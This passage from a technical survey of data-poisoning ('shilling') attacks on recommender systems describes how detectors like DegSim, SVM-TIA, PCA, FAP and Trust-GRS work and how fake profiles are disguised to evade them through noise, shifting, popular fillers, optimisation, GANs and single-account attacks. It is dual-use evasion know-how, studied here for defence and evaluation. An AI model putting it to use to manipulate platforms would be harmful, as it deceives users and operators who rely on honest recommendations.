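This is the filler mean target difference, and Williams subtracts the average over all users from it. A segment profile has a raw difference of 5 − 1 = 4, the largest possible on a five-star scale. The fake profile in the table scores only 1.5, less than the honest user's 2.5, so this feature would not help catch an average attack.

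The last feature compares profiles with each other. Degree of Similarity (DegSim) is a user's average correlation with the $k$ most similar users, a group $N_k(u)$ that typically has 25 members:

$$\text{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N_k(u)}\text{sim}(u,v)$$

Koh and colleagues clustered their poisoned points, which got them past a filter that deletes any point far from its neighbours. In DegSim, the same closeness counts as evidence of an attack, because profiles built by one rule tend to be more alike than those of real people. The ratings of two users who have only a few films in common can correlate strongly by chance, so a variant of DegSim gives such pairs less weight.

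### Four detectors

Williams trained a classifier on these and other features, using real MovieLens users as the honest examples and generated profiles as the fakes. It wrongly flagged about 3% of honest users. Over all 943 users, that would be about 28 people, three times the number of fakes in a 1% attack. But leaving out the wrongly flagged users raised the average prediction error only from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which was not statistically significant.

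*SVM-TIA a shilling attack detection method based on SVM and target item analysis* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2016) added a second phase that uses what the fake profiles have in common. The first phase is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of examples to leave the widest gap. An earlier version, *A Shilling Attack Detection Method Based on SVM and Target Item Analysis* (2015), notes that fakes are so scarce in the training data that the two classes are badly unbalanced. A classifier could then score well by labelling every profile genuine, so the method creates additional artificial examples of fakes near the boundary before training.

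The SVM produces a rough list of suspects. In the second phase, target item analysis, the detector counts how many suspects gave each item the top rating. The item with an unusually high count is the likely target, and the detector keeps only the suspects who promoted it.

In the earlier example of 10,000 real users and 100 fakes, the detector flagged 90 fakes and 500 honest users. If only ten of those 500 gave the target five stars, the second phase reduces the honest share of the list from 85% to 10%. It can't recover the ten fakes that the SVM missed. It could also pick the wrong item if 200 of the honest suspects gave the same hit film five stars, because that film would have twice as many top ratings as the target. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, tested SVM-TIA on fake profiles chosen by optimisation, and it classified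 about 30% of them as normal.

The method of Mehta and Nejdl (2009) needs no labelled examples. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a large table by a few patterns that account for most of its variation. The detector first rescales each user's ratings to the same mean and spread, then calculates how strongly every pair of users varies together. From these values it extracts the leading patterns, or components, and a loading $a_{uj}$ that says how much user $u$ contributes to component $j$. It adds up the squares over the first $m$ components,

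$$s_u=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_{uj}^2,$$

and flags the users with the lowest totals. Real users share broad tastes and so contribute to the main patterns, while a profile with random fillers contributes little.

Suppose four real users each have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and two fakes have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but none with the real users. The real users' shared pattern has a strength (its eigenvalue) of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the fakes' pattern has a strength of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. With a single component, each real user scores 0.25 and each fake scores 0, so the detector correctly flags the two fakes. A third fake would raise the strength of the fakes' pattern to 2.8, making it the leading component, and the detector would flag real users instead. With thousands of real users, it takes more fakes to mislead the detector, but the method still depends on the fakes being a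 small group with their own pattern.

PCA does poorly on other data. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) reports that it found hardly any fake users on Ciao, a set of product reviews, for any attack or attack size tested, including the traditional hand-designed attacks. On the Douban data, a detector trained on partly labelled examples found no fakes at a 1% attack size, so a simple attack can escape detection just by being small.

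*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a detector meant to work whatever strategy the attacker used. FAP starts with a few accounts already known to be fake. It treats users and items as a network, with a link wherever a user has rated an item. It passes suspicion scores from the known fakes to the items they rated, from those items to other users who rated them, and back again. After several rounds, it flags the accounts with the highest scores as suspects.

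In a simplified version, an item's score is the average of its raters' scores, and a user's score is the average over the items they rated. Say an obscure target has five ratings, four from fakes and one from an honest fan, and all five users also rated a popular film that has 100 ratings. One of the fakes is known and starts at 1; everyone else starts at 0. The target gets a score of 1/5 = 0.20 and the popular film 1/100 = 0.01. The three unknown fakes and the honest fan then each score 0.105, about ten times as much as someone who rated only the popular film.

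Extra ratings weaken the signal. If the fakes had rated 50 such popular films instead of one, the unknown fakes would score only 0.014, compared with 0.01 for other users. Real versions of FAP weight the links more carefully, but this dilution may be one reason fillers help an attacker against a detector that doesn't examine rating patterns. Researchers still test new attacks, such as AlignPoison in 2026, against FAP.

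### Noise, shifts and popular fillers

Detectors trained on fixed attacks invite small changes to those attacks. Williams, Mobasher and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of obfuscated attacks in collaborative recommender systems*, studied three:

- Noise injection adds a small random amount to each filler rating, so that an average-attack profile no longer follows the averages so closely.
- User shifting raises or lowers a fake user's filler ratings by the same amount, with a different amount for each fake user.
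- Target shifting rates the target one step below the maximum, or one step above the minimum if the aim is to demote it.

Target shifting had little effect on detection. This is probably because an average-attack profile usually includes other five-star ratings, so the detector can treat one of them as the target and still find that the rest of the profile follows the averages too closely.

Noise injection and user shifting worked much better. When Williams used them to disguise average attacks that promoted a film, the share of fakes detected fell by more than 37% for profiles with few fillers, and results for the random attack were similar. Among attacks that demoted a film, the share fell by more than 30% for the average attack and more than 50% for the random attack. Profiles with many fillers were easier to catch even in disguise, because each extra rating gives the detector more evidence.

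The noisy and shifted profiles raised the target's predicted rating almost as much as the original profiles did, at a 1% attack size with the most effective number of fillers and no detector running. This result undermines the argument that attackers who depart from the known patterns must accept weaker attacks.

User shifting probably weakens the attack so little because the recommender compared users by correlation, which ignores whether somebody rates generously or harshly overall. If the fake profile's filler ratings drop from 3 and 4 to 2 and 3, they still rise and fall with the same films, so the change has little effect on the recommender. But the detector's measure, MeanVar, compares the ratings with the films' averages, and its result goes from 0 to 1, the same as the honest user's.

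With the detector running, user shifting was the most effective version of both the average and the random attack. Noise injection helped the average attack but slightly weakened the random one, whose ratings were already noisy.

Williams then changed the recommender so that when two users shared fewer than 50 films, their similarity was multiplied by $n/50$, where $n$ is the number of films they shared. A fake profile with 50 random fillers from the 1,682 MovieLens films would share only about three of them with an average user, so its influence would fall to about 6% of what it was. With this discount and the detector together, the largest rise from any of these attacks was 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary recommender. Williams cautioned that the discount might work less well against attacks that concentrate on popular items, because their fake profiles share more films with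 real users.

The next disguise was to use popular films as fillers. The average-over-popular attack, which researchers usually trace to Hurley and colleagues in 2009, rates films near their averages, like the average attack, but picks them from the most popular part of the catalogue. This removes the excess of obscure films and makes the fake profiles vary together with real ones. In the PCA example, if all six users had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, all six would get the same score and the detector could not pick out the fakes.

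Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) report in *Statistical attack detection* that an attacker can build effective profiles that escape every detector proposed until then, including PCA. In a companion paper, Cheng and Hurley attacked recommenders that group similar users together. The profiles that worked best had little in common with one another, so they were easy to hide from PCA without making the attack ineffective.

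However, Hurley and colleagues could catch their own disguised profiles with a more carefully designed statistical detector. A profile full of popular films may pass a test for obscure ones but still lack the usual mix of popular and less popular films. The researchers left open whether profiles statistically identical to genuine ones could be effective at all.

### Following the target item

A disguise can change the fillers freely, but the target item's position has to rise or the attack has failed. Williams describes a check on items instead of profiles, borrowed from factory quality control. For a group of similar items with overall mean $\bar X$, average standard deviation $\bar S$ and about $n$ ratings each, an item is suspicious if its average rating exceeds approximately

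$$\bar X+\frac{3\bar S}{\sqrt{n-0.5}}$$

In the earlier example, ten fake five-star ratings raised the average of a film with 20 honest ratings from 3.0 to 3.67. If similar films average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 30 ratings each, the limit is 3.55, and the film exceeds it however well the fake profiles imitate real users. A film that is better than its peers would also exceed the limit, so the check can only flag films for further investigation.

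Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look for the corresponding change in the list of numbers the model uses to represent each item. They try to detect shifts like the one in the opening example, where adding the two fake profiles moved Film C's number from −1 to 1.

Recent detectors combine evidence about items and users. *Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends recommenders built on graph neural networks, which calculate each user's representation from the items linked to that user, and each item's representation from its users. Fake profiles can do extra harm in these networks because their influence spreads across several links. Mu and colleagues noticed that a model learns fake profiles faster than real ones, probably because the fakes are few and similar. In a trial on Douban, the 0.5% of the data with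 the lowest error early in training was entirely fake, but the lowest 5% was 81% fake. Deleting increasing amounts of low-error data reduced the recommender's performance by up to 41%.

The defence therefore uses a small low-error group only as a starting point. It treats items that this group rates unusually often as likely targets, then scores every user by their links to those items. This resembles target item analysis, but it needs no labelled fakes and can find accounts outside the starting group. The recommender then gives less weight to suspicious links instead of deleting them.

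Mu and colleagues tested PCA, FAP and Trust-GRS against twelve newer attacks on three datasets. PCA and FAP left the hit ratios nearly unchanged, while Trust-GRS reduced all of them to zero. But the hit ratios were small even before detection. On MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings, the strongest attack put the target in the top 50 for only about three users in a thousand, so the PCA and FAP results are weak evidence of how those detectors would perform against an attack that reaches many people.

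Other recent work uses information beyond the ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) tests its fake profiles against an outlier detector that examines each user's personal attributes and a compressed version of their ratings. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* (2026) separates stable relationships from changing ones, and its analysis of real, unlabelled data found contradictory writing styles in suspicious accounts' reviews. To pass checks like these, a fake user needs consistent personal attributes and a consistent writing style as well as plausible ratings.

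None of the twelve attacks in the Trust-GRS test was designed to defeat that defence. An obvious next step for attackers is to create fake profiles that a model learns no faster than real ones. Mu and colleagues found that the error tended to fall faster for simpler attacks, so more elaborate fakes may already be harder to tell from real profiles this way.

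## Fake profiles optimised under a budget and a model of real users

Hurley and colleagues left open whether fake profiles that match real ones statistically could still promote an item. Hand-written rules are a poor way to find out, because the attacker has to guess which filler items will look ordinary and which will help the target. The attacker can instead set a budget of accounts and ratings, model real users' behaviour, and use an optimiser to search for the most effective profiles that satisfy both constraints. Li and colleagues published an early version of this attack, and several later researchers used it as a baseline.

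### From the strongest ratings to plausible ones

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, after shifting the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2.

The hardest choice within the caps described earlier is which films each fake user rates, because there are so many possible combinations. The undisguised attack picks the films at random and optimises only the ratings, using projected gradient ascent (PGA). Each iteration changes the ratings slightly to increase the gain, then resets any rating beyond ±2 to the nearest limit, which is the projection.

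To take each step, the attacker needs to know how far one fake rating moves the model. With one number per user and per item, and the users' numbers held fixed, the effect of fake user $v$'s rating on item $i$'s number is

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{vi}}=\frac{p_v}{\lambda+\sum_u p_u^2}$$

where the sum runs over everyone who rated the item. In the opening example, film C had one honest and two fake ratings, all from users with the number +1. Leaving out $\lambda$, one extra star in one fake rating moves film C's number by 1/3. If 300 such users had rated the film, it would move by only 1/300.

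The disguised attack adds the prior introduced earlier, with a mean $\xi$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each item and the weight $\beta$ on the attacker's gain. If the gain rises steadily by $g$ for each extra star, completing the square shows that the fake ratings follow another normal distribution:

$$r\sim\mathcal{N}(\xi+\beta g\sigma^2,\ \sigma^2)$$

With $\beta=0.6$ and $g=1$, a film whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 gets fake ratings that average 0.6 stars too high. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the excess is only 0.15 stars. The attack therefore puts most of its distortion into films that divide opinion, where an unusual rating attracts less attention.

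In practice the gain depends on all the fake ratings together, through a retrained model, so no such formula exists. Li and colleagues approximate the distribution with Langevin dynamics, which updates each rating by

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\frac{s}{2}\left(-\frac{r_t-\xi}{\sigma^2}+\beta\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial r}\right)+\text{noise of variance }s$$

for a small step size $s$. The first term in the brackets pulls the rating back towards the film's average, and the second pushes it towards a higher gain. The random noise keeps the ratings spread out. Without it they would settle on a single best compromise, and fake profiles that resemble each other too closely are what detectors such as DegSim look for.

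This procedure produces a rating for every film, so the attacker keeps only the ratings furthest from zero, up to the number of films each fake user may rate, and reduces any beyond ±2 to ±2. In the published formulas, a film's mean and spread are averages over all users. If an unrated film counts as zero, a rarely rated film has a mean and spread near zero and its rating is seldom kept, so the fake users rate mostly popular films, as real users do.

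But keeping the largest values also favours extreme opinions. Suppose an attacker draws 1,000 ratings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then keeps the 25 furthest from 0. All 25 would typically lie beyond about ±2.2, so the profile would contain only the highest and lowest possible ratings, which is unrealistic even though each draw was realistic.

In Li and colleagues' tests, PGA increased the prediction error the most, and the disguised attack increased it slightly less. Both did more damage than fake users who gave random ratings to random films. The researchers then used a paired t-test to compare the films that fake and real users had rated. The test detected a difference for PGA (p < 0.05) but not for the disguised attack with $\beta=0.6$ (p ≈ 0.7).

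### What a p-value of 0.7 means

A paired t-test checks whether the average difference between matched observations is further from zero than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if there were no true difference. A low p-value is evidence that fake and real users differ, but a high one means only that this test found no evidence of a difference with this much data.

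The p-value depends heavily on the amount of data. If the average difference is a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences, 50 pairs give a p-value of about 0.5 and 1,000 pairs give about 0.002, even though the fakes are equally unusual in both cases.

Differences can also cancel out, as in this invented example:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users who rated it | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
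| Fake users who rated it | 60% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Difference | −20 | +20 | −20 | +20 |

The average difference is zero, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible, even though a film-by-film comparison would show that the fake users have different habits. Li and colleagues give few details of what they paired. If they compared similar shares of users, the average difference would depend only on how many films the users in each group rate, not on which films.

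They also used the t-test to choose $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ made the attack stronger but lowered the p-value, and they settled on 0.6 because the p-value levelled off there without weakening the attack much. This shows that an attacker can tune profiles to pass this particular test, but a detector that uses other statistics might still catch them.

One likely weakness is that the prior treats each film separately. People who enjoyed the first part of a trilogy tend to enjoy the second, but ratings drawn film by film don't reproduce that correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that defenders look for changes in such correlations, since optimising the ratings may disturb them.

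### Leaving a light trace

The "light trace" objective mentioned earlier adds a penalty for changing predictions $\hat r$ from their values $\bar r$ before the attack:

$$G=\pm\,w\sum_{u}\hat r_{ut}\;-\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{unrated}}(\hat r_{ui}-\bar r_{ui})^2$$

Here $t$ is the target item, $w$ is the weight on moving it, and the sign is positive for promotion and negative for demotion.

In one test, Li and colleagues tried to demote a film with an average predicted rating of 0.8 on the shifted scale. The attack lowered it to about −0.3 without the penalty on side effects and to about −0.1 with it. The penalty thus reduced the attack's effect by roughly 0.2 of 1.1 points, or 18%. The penalty also appears to cover the target film's own predicted ratings, which works directly against the attacker's goal, so some of the reduction may not be due to stealth.

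The penalty does not make the fake accounts look more real, so an attacker who wants to hide both the attack's effect and the profiles also needs the prior.

### Choosing fillers with a copy of the recommender

Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They formally limit the attack to at most $m$ fake users, each rating the target item and at most $n$ filler items with ordinary whole-number ratings. Beyond these limits, they disguise the fake profiles through how they fill them in.

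The attacker first trains a copy of the recommender, then adjusts it to behave like one that has been successfully poisoned, favouring the target while remaining accurate for other items. The attacker then adds a fake user who has rated only the target, and uses the items the copy predicts this user would like most as fillers. The fake user's tastes therefore fit the patterns the recommender has learned from real people.

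Each time an item is used as a filler, it becomes less likely to be chosen for later profiles. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-100K, or about 47 profiles, the most common filler for the film examined appeared in only 13. This variety makes the group of profiles harder to recognise. It also made the attack stronger, because it links the target to more of the catalogue.

The attacker draws the filler ratings from normal distributions fitted to the real data. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the NeuMF model in these tests uses only whether a user rated an item, not the number of stars. The detector does use the stars, so the attacker can choose them solely to mislead it.

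Huang and colleagues then ran SVM-TIA, the two-phase detector described earlier, with a classifier trained on 300 real users and 300 fakes from the attack it had to catch. The results for a 5% attack size, with randomly chosen target films, were:

| Attack | HR@10, no detector | Fakes missed | HR@10 with SVM-TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0078 | 0.2% | 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0081 | 1.3% | 0.0019 |
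| PGA | 0.0090 | 3.0% | 0.0031 |
| Fillers chosen with the copy | 0.0151 | 23.4% | 0.0067 |

Without any attack, HR@10 was 0.0025, which means the average target film was recommended to between two and three of the dataset's 943 users. The new attack raised this to about 14 people, or about six with the detector running.

The random and bandwagon attacks also drew ratings from fitted normal distributions, but the detector still caught almost all of their fake profiles, so realistic ratings were not enough to evade it. The choice of films probably explains most of the difference in detection rates. Randomly chosen filler films include many obscure ones, which raise RDMA and WDMA even when the ratings are ordinary.

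At 5%, the detector caught about 36 of the 47 fakes but also removed 13% of real users, or about 122 people, so more than three quarters of the deleted accounts were genuine. Target item analysis should have cleared many of these real users, as it did for the simpler attacks, but it didn't help much here, probably because the first phase had already flagged about 133 real users. The second phase's threshold for treating a film as a likely target was slightly more than four top ratings from suspects, and many popular films would pass that threshold among 133 ordinary people.

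At a 1% attack size, the new attack's advantage disappeared. There were only about nine fake profiles, and the detector missed about a third of them. HR@10 was 0.0046 without the detector and 0.0029 with it, barely above the starting value and identical to the result for the other three attacks.

Huang and colleagues also tested fake profiles that included the target only if the selection method happened to choose it, which would undermine any detector that counts top ratings. With 5% fake users and no detector, HR@10 reached 0.0064 instead of 0.0151, so the attack lost about 70% of its gain. The comparison isn't exact, because they also switched off the limit on reusing fillers, but it suggests that avoiding the target weakens the attack considerably. The other three attacks had no noticeable effect in this setting.

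### Concentrating on influential users

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also aimed directly to get the target item into users' top ten recommendations. They designed the fake profiles around a few hundred real users whose ratings most affect the predictions for that item.

They find those users with an influence function, which estimates how a prediction would change if someone deleted one rating, without retraining the model. For user $k$'s rating of item $j$, the estimated change in user $o$'s predicted rating of the target is

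$$\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla\hat r_{ot}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{kj}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings. The gradient $\nabla\ell_{kj}$ describes how the deleted rating was pulling on the model's parameters. The inverse of $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and $\nabla\hat r_{ot}$ converts the parameter change into a change in the prediction. Adding up the absolute changes gives each user a score, and the attack concentrates on the 400 highest scorers.

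The optimiser then gives every item a value for each fake user, but Fang and colleagues use these values only to choose 20 filler items. They draw the filler ratings from a normal distribution around each item's real average, because the optimised values might not look like real users' ratings. The target item gets the maximum rating.

They compared their attack with both of Li and colleagues' methods, with and without an SVM detector trained on examples of each attack. On Yelp reviews, HR@10 changed as follows when the detector was switched on:

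| Attack size | PGA | Disguised by sampling | Influence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16.2% → 0.6% | 17.6% → 2.8% | 22.6% → 4.7% |
| 1% | 41.6% → 11.4% | 41.0% → 15.9% | 44.2% → 18.3% |
| 5% | 64.4% → 40.8% | 64.3% → 42.2% | 68.1% → 45.0% |

The disguise mattered most when there were few fake users. At 0.5% fake users, the influence-based attack kept 21% of its hit ratio under detection, compared with 4% for PGA. At 5%, or 577 fake users, the figures were 66% and 63%, probably because enough fakes escape detection for even a poorly disguised attack to succeed.

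Choosing influential users helped only slightly. At 1%, the hit ratio was 44.2% with influential users, as shown in the table, compared with 41.7% with 400 random users and 43.2% with all users.

These hit ratios are far higher than those on MovieLens-100K, but the recommenders differed, and so did the number of honest ratings the attackers had to compete with. A 1% attack on Yelp adds about 115 top ratings to a target, while the average item has 20 ratings. On MovieLens-100K, it adds about nine, while the average film has 59. Attacks of the same percentage size can therefore differ greatly in how many fake ratings they add relative to honest ones, and in how easy they are to detect. Any operator who monitors individual items would probably notice a restaurant going from 20 reviews to 135.

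### How strong the undisguised attacks really were

Without a detector, the sampled disguise did slightly better than PGA in seven of Fang and colleagues' ten comparisons on Yelp and a music dataset. It is more likely that PGA was a weak benchmark than that stealth made the attack stronger. PGA chooses its fillers at random and maximises predicted ratings, so it wastes effort on users who would never have the target near their top ten.

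Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, give another reason for doubt. The exact effect of changing the fake data $\hat X$ on the attacker's loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\hat X}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\hat X}$$

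The second part accounts for how the victim model's parameters $\theta^*$ change when the model trains on the fake data. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier attackers ignored this part completely, and report that a more exact calculation produces a much stronger attack. Li and colleagues seem to be a partial exception, because their calculation lets the items' numbers respond to the fake ratings. But it holds the real users' numbers fixed, so their steps are only approximate.

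This affects any estimate of how much strength an attack loses by being disguised. If better optimisation would have made the undisguised attack twice as strong, comparing the disguised attack with the weaker undisguised version underestimates that loss.

Tang and colleagues also object that in earlier experiments, attackers optimised against an exact copy of the victim's model. Such an attack may work less well on a different recommender. Huang and colleagues later tested a mild version of this problem by changing the number of layers in the victim's network. On MovieLens-100K, their attack's HR@10 stayed almost the same for random targets, at 0.0150, but fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141 for unpopular targets.

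### Hiding by being few

Many detectors rely on fake accounts having something in common. An attacker can defeat these detectors by using very few accounts, if each has enough influence.

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2023) presents SUI-Attack, which adds only one fake user with at most 50 items. (This Huang is not the author of the NeuMF attack.) The method treats users and items as a network and chooses which items to link to the fake user. The candidates are mostly items that share real users with the target, plus a few popular ones to make the profile less conspicuous. The choice is again guided by an influence function, which here favours making the fake user resemble influential real users.

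Huang tested the attack on seven recommenders and three datasets, measuring how many users saw the target in their top 50. These are some of the results for Tools & Home Improvement, a set of product ratings by 1,208 users:

| Recommender | One fake user, best older attack | One fake user, SUI-Attack | 50 fake users, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemCF | 4.2% | 19.4% | 29.5% |
| VAE | 24.1% | 63.6% | 99.2% |
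| LightGCN | 0.0% | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| WMF | 0.4% | 0.7% | 8.1% |

One account reached about two thirds of the best 50-account result on ItemCF and VAE, but less than a tenth of it on WMF. The published comparison doesn't include hit ratios from before the attack, so the gains are uncertain. On VAE, the hit ratio was 20.3% with a single random profile, and the target may have been reaching many of those users anyway.

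One account can matter so much partly because the average item in this dataset has only 3.3 ratings, which makes one more a substantial addition. The same account would probably have much less effect on a platform where the target has thousands of ratings.

The claim that SUI-Attack is invisible rests mostly on argument. Huang considered a single fake user too difficult to detect and ran the detector only on the version with 50 fake users, which were harder to find than those from other attacks. A lone account escapes detectors that look for groups, including target item analysis, but it can still look odd on its own. On Automotive, another of the three datasets, the average real user has seven ratings, so a fake profile that used the full allowance of 50 ratings would be about seven times the normal length.

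Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, use a handful of accounts and a detour. Their attack looks for a "trigger item" that is easier to promote than the target, and builds fake profiles that contain both. As the recommender begins to suggest the trigger more often, it also learns that people who like the trigger like the target. The attacker minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

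where each loss is low when the recommender ranks that item highly. An attacker promoting an obscure novel, for example, might pair it with a thriller that many of the intended readers would probably accept.

Mao and colleagues tested attack sizes of 0.1% and 0.05%, or between one and 15 fake users. They calculated these percentages from the half of the data available to the attacker, so the attacks were about half as large relative to all real users. On Amazon book data with the WRMF recommender, ten fake users raised the share of targeted users who saw the promoted book in their top 20 from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. Tang and colleagues' attack, used for comparison, left the share at zero in both cases.

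The relative improvement is large, but the absolute numbers are tiny. All the book results are multiples of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050. If the test group had 1,050 users, ten fake accounts reached twelve of them and five accounts reached four.

The MovieLens results are harder to interpret, because the target film was already popular and the measurements were noisy. With three fake users, the Mult-VAE recommender's hit ratio rose from 6.41% to 6.72%. But two measurements without any attack gave 6.41% and 7.04%, a difference twice as large as that rise. The rise with the WRMF recommender, from 5.36% to 6.51%, is more convincing.

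Mao and colleagues present the small attack size mainly as a way to use fewer accounts, and caution that it doesn't guarantee stealth. The trigger can expose the attack. Suppose that, out of 20,000 users, 20 have bought the target and 200 have bought the trigger. If the purchases were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.2 users, so ten accounts with both items would stand out. However, real users' data also contain many strongly associated pairs, such as a novel and its sequel, and a catalogue of 20,000 books has about 200 million possible pairs to check. Mao and colleagues also studied a version in which only some of the fake profiles contain both items, which weakens this statistical trace but preserves only part of the promotion effect.

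## Fake profiles generated by networks trained to look real

Li and colleagues described honest users by the mean and spread of each film's ratings, which ignores how a user's ratings of different films are related. An attacker can instead train a neural network on whole profiles so that it learns these relationships. The best-known attacks of this kind use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique that first became popular for producing realistic images.

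A GAN alternates between training a discriminator of the kind described earlier and training a generator, a second network that turns random numbers or a real user's ratings into a fake profile. The generator is trained to make the discriminator assign its fake profiles a higher probability of being real.

### What the discriminator measures

With $P$ and $Q$ again the distributions of real and fake profiles, and $C(x)$ the discriminator's estimate for profile $x$, training looks for

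$$\min_{Q}\max_{C}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log C(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log(1-C(x))]$$

A profile that appears among real users with probability $p$ and among fakes with probability $q$ contributes $p\log C+q\log(1-C)$ to the discriminator's objective, where $C$ is the estimated probability that the profile is real. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate, $C=p/(p+q)$. If the profile is three times as common among the fakes, this estimate is 1/4, and the generator gains by producing the profile less often. Once $p$ equals $q$ for every profile, every estimate is 1/2 and the discriminator does no better than chance.

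Substituting the best estimate into the objective gives $2\,\text{JS}(P,Q)-2\log 2$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ and $Q$ from an equal mixture of the two, which is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. With an ideal discriminator, the generator would therefore match real profiles in every respect, and the attacker would never have to choose a statistic to match. An actual discriminator has a fixed form and learns from perhaps a thousand real profiles, so it fails to detect some differences.

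A GAN trained only to imitate real users isn't trained to promote or demote any item. To add that goal, the attacker can alter the generated profiles after training or include the goal in the generator's loss.

### Realistic profiles first, the attack second

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) say in *Adversarial Recommendation* that they were the first to produce fake users with a GAN. They considered combining realism and the attack's goal in a single loss, but chose what they saw as the simpler method. They trained the GAN until it converged, drew 64 fake users from it, and then adjusted those users' ratings.

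The GAN they chose, DCGAN, works on images, so they arranged each user's ratings of 1,682 films as a picture of 29 by 58 pixels, with zero for an unrated film. An image network learns patterns among neighbouring pixels, which makes sense for a face, but films with neighbouring catalogue numbers may have nothing else in common.

To check realism, Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared, for each film, the shares of real and fake users who had left it unrated or given it one, two, three, four or five stars. The distance between the two sets of shares, averaged over all films, was close to zero.

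A total variation distance close to zero is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds, because most of the data are empty and even blank profiles would score close to zero. On MovieLens 100K, the average film has ratings from only 6.3% of users. Fake users who rated nothing would have a distance of 0.10 for a film that 10% of real users have rated, and an average distance of 0.063 across the catalogue.

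The second check compared the ten largest eigenvalues of the matrix that records how films' ratings vary together. As in the PCA detector, an eigenvalue measures the strength of a pattern but does not identify the films in it. Suppose that among real users, films A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and film C is unrelated to both. The eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. They are exactly the same if the fake users' tastes link A with C instead. Christakopoulou and Banerjee also found similar eigenvalues when they pooled real and fake users, although a mismatch of this kind should change the pooled eigenvalues. But on MovieLens 1M, the dataset they plotted, real users made up about 90% of the pool, so the change may have been small.

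In the second step, the attacker can retrain a copy of the recommender but has no formula for how its predictions respond to the fake ratings. Christakopoulou and Banerjee estimate the response by trial. If $Z$ is the table of fake ratings and $f(Z)$ the quantity to reduce, such as the target's predicted rating, then

$$\nabla f(Z)\approx\frac{1}{a}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\big(f(Z+aZ_h)-f(Z)\big)\,Z_h$$

Each $Z_h$ is a pattern of small changes taken from the main patterns in $Z$, and $a$ is the size of the trial step. If a trial step of 0.5 lowers the predicted rating from 4.0 to 3.9, the slope is −0.2 and the attacker moves further in that direction. With five patterns, each update takes six evaluations, so 21 updates take 126. Each evaluation briefly retrains the recommender from its previous state.

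During these updates, the only realism constraint is that ratings must be whole numbers from zero to five. Christakopoulou and Banerjee tracked the distance between the fake profiles and real users and report that it stayed near zero, but the optimisation does not enforce this.

The experiments were mostly attempts to demote films. When the attack targeted one user's top-ranked film, it pushed the film out of that user's top ten for 53 of 55 users. Lowering a film's predicted rating among everyone who hadn't rated it was much harder. Only six of 29 films reached the goal of a one-star drop, and another six didn't fall at all.

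Attacking the prediction for the user expected to like the film most was more effective, and it also changed the predictions for similar users. In one example, the film's predicted rating fell by an average of 8 among the five users expected to like it most and rose by almost 6 among the five expected to like it least. The predicted ratings of the top user's own favourite films dropped by more than 60.

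These are changes on a five-star scale. They suggest that the recommender was badly overfitted, since its penalty on large numbers was very weak. An operator who looked at the predicted ratings would see that something was wrong. The fake profiles themselves may have been hard to spot, but Christakopoulou and Banerjee didn't run a detector.

### Extending a real user's profile

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced AUSH, in which the attacker picks a real user as a template and copies a random sample of that user's ratings as fillers. The target item gets five stars. The generator supplies ratings only for a few "selected items", such as popular films in the target's genre. On MovieLens 100K, a fake profile contained 90 copied ratings, three generated ones and the rating of the target.

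The generator minimises the GAN objective plus two other terms:

$$\sum_{j}(x_j-r_j)^2+\sum_{j\in S}(5-x_j)^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected items, $x_j$ is the generated rating of item $j$, and $r_j$ is the template user's own rating, or zero if there is none. The first sum, the reconstruction loss, covers selected items that the template user has rated and a sample of those they haven't. It keeps the new ratings consistent with the copied ones. The second, the shilling loss, pushes the ratings of selected items towards five stars so that the fake user resembles users who like those items. If the template user gave a selected film two stars, a generated rating of 3.5 minimises the sum of these two terms.

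Neither term mentions the target item. Its promotion comes from the fixed five-star rating, and the shilling loss only decides whom the attack reaches.

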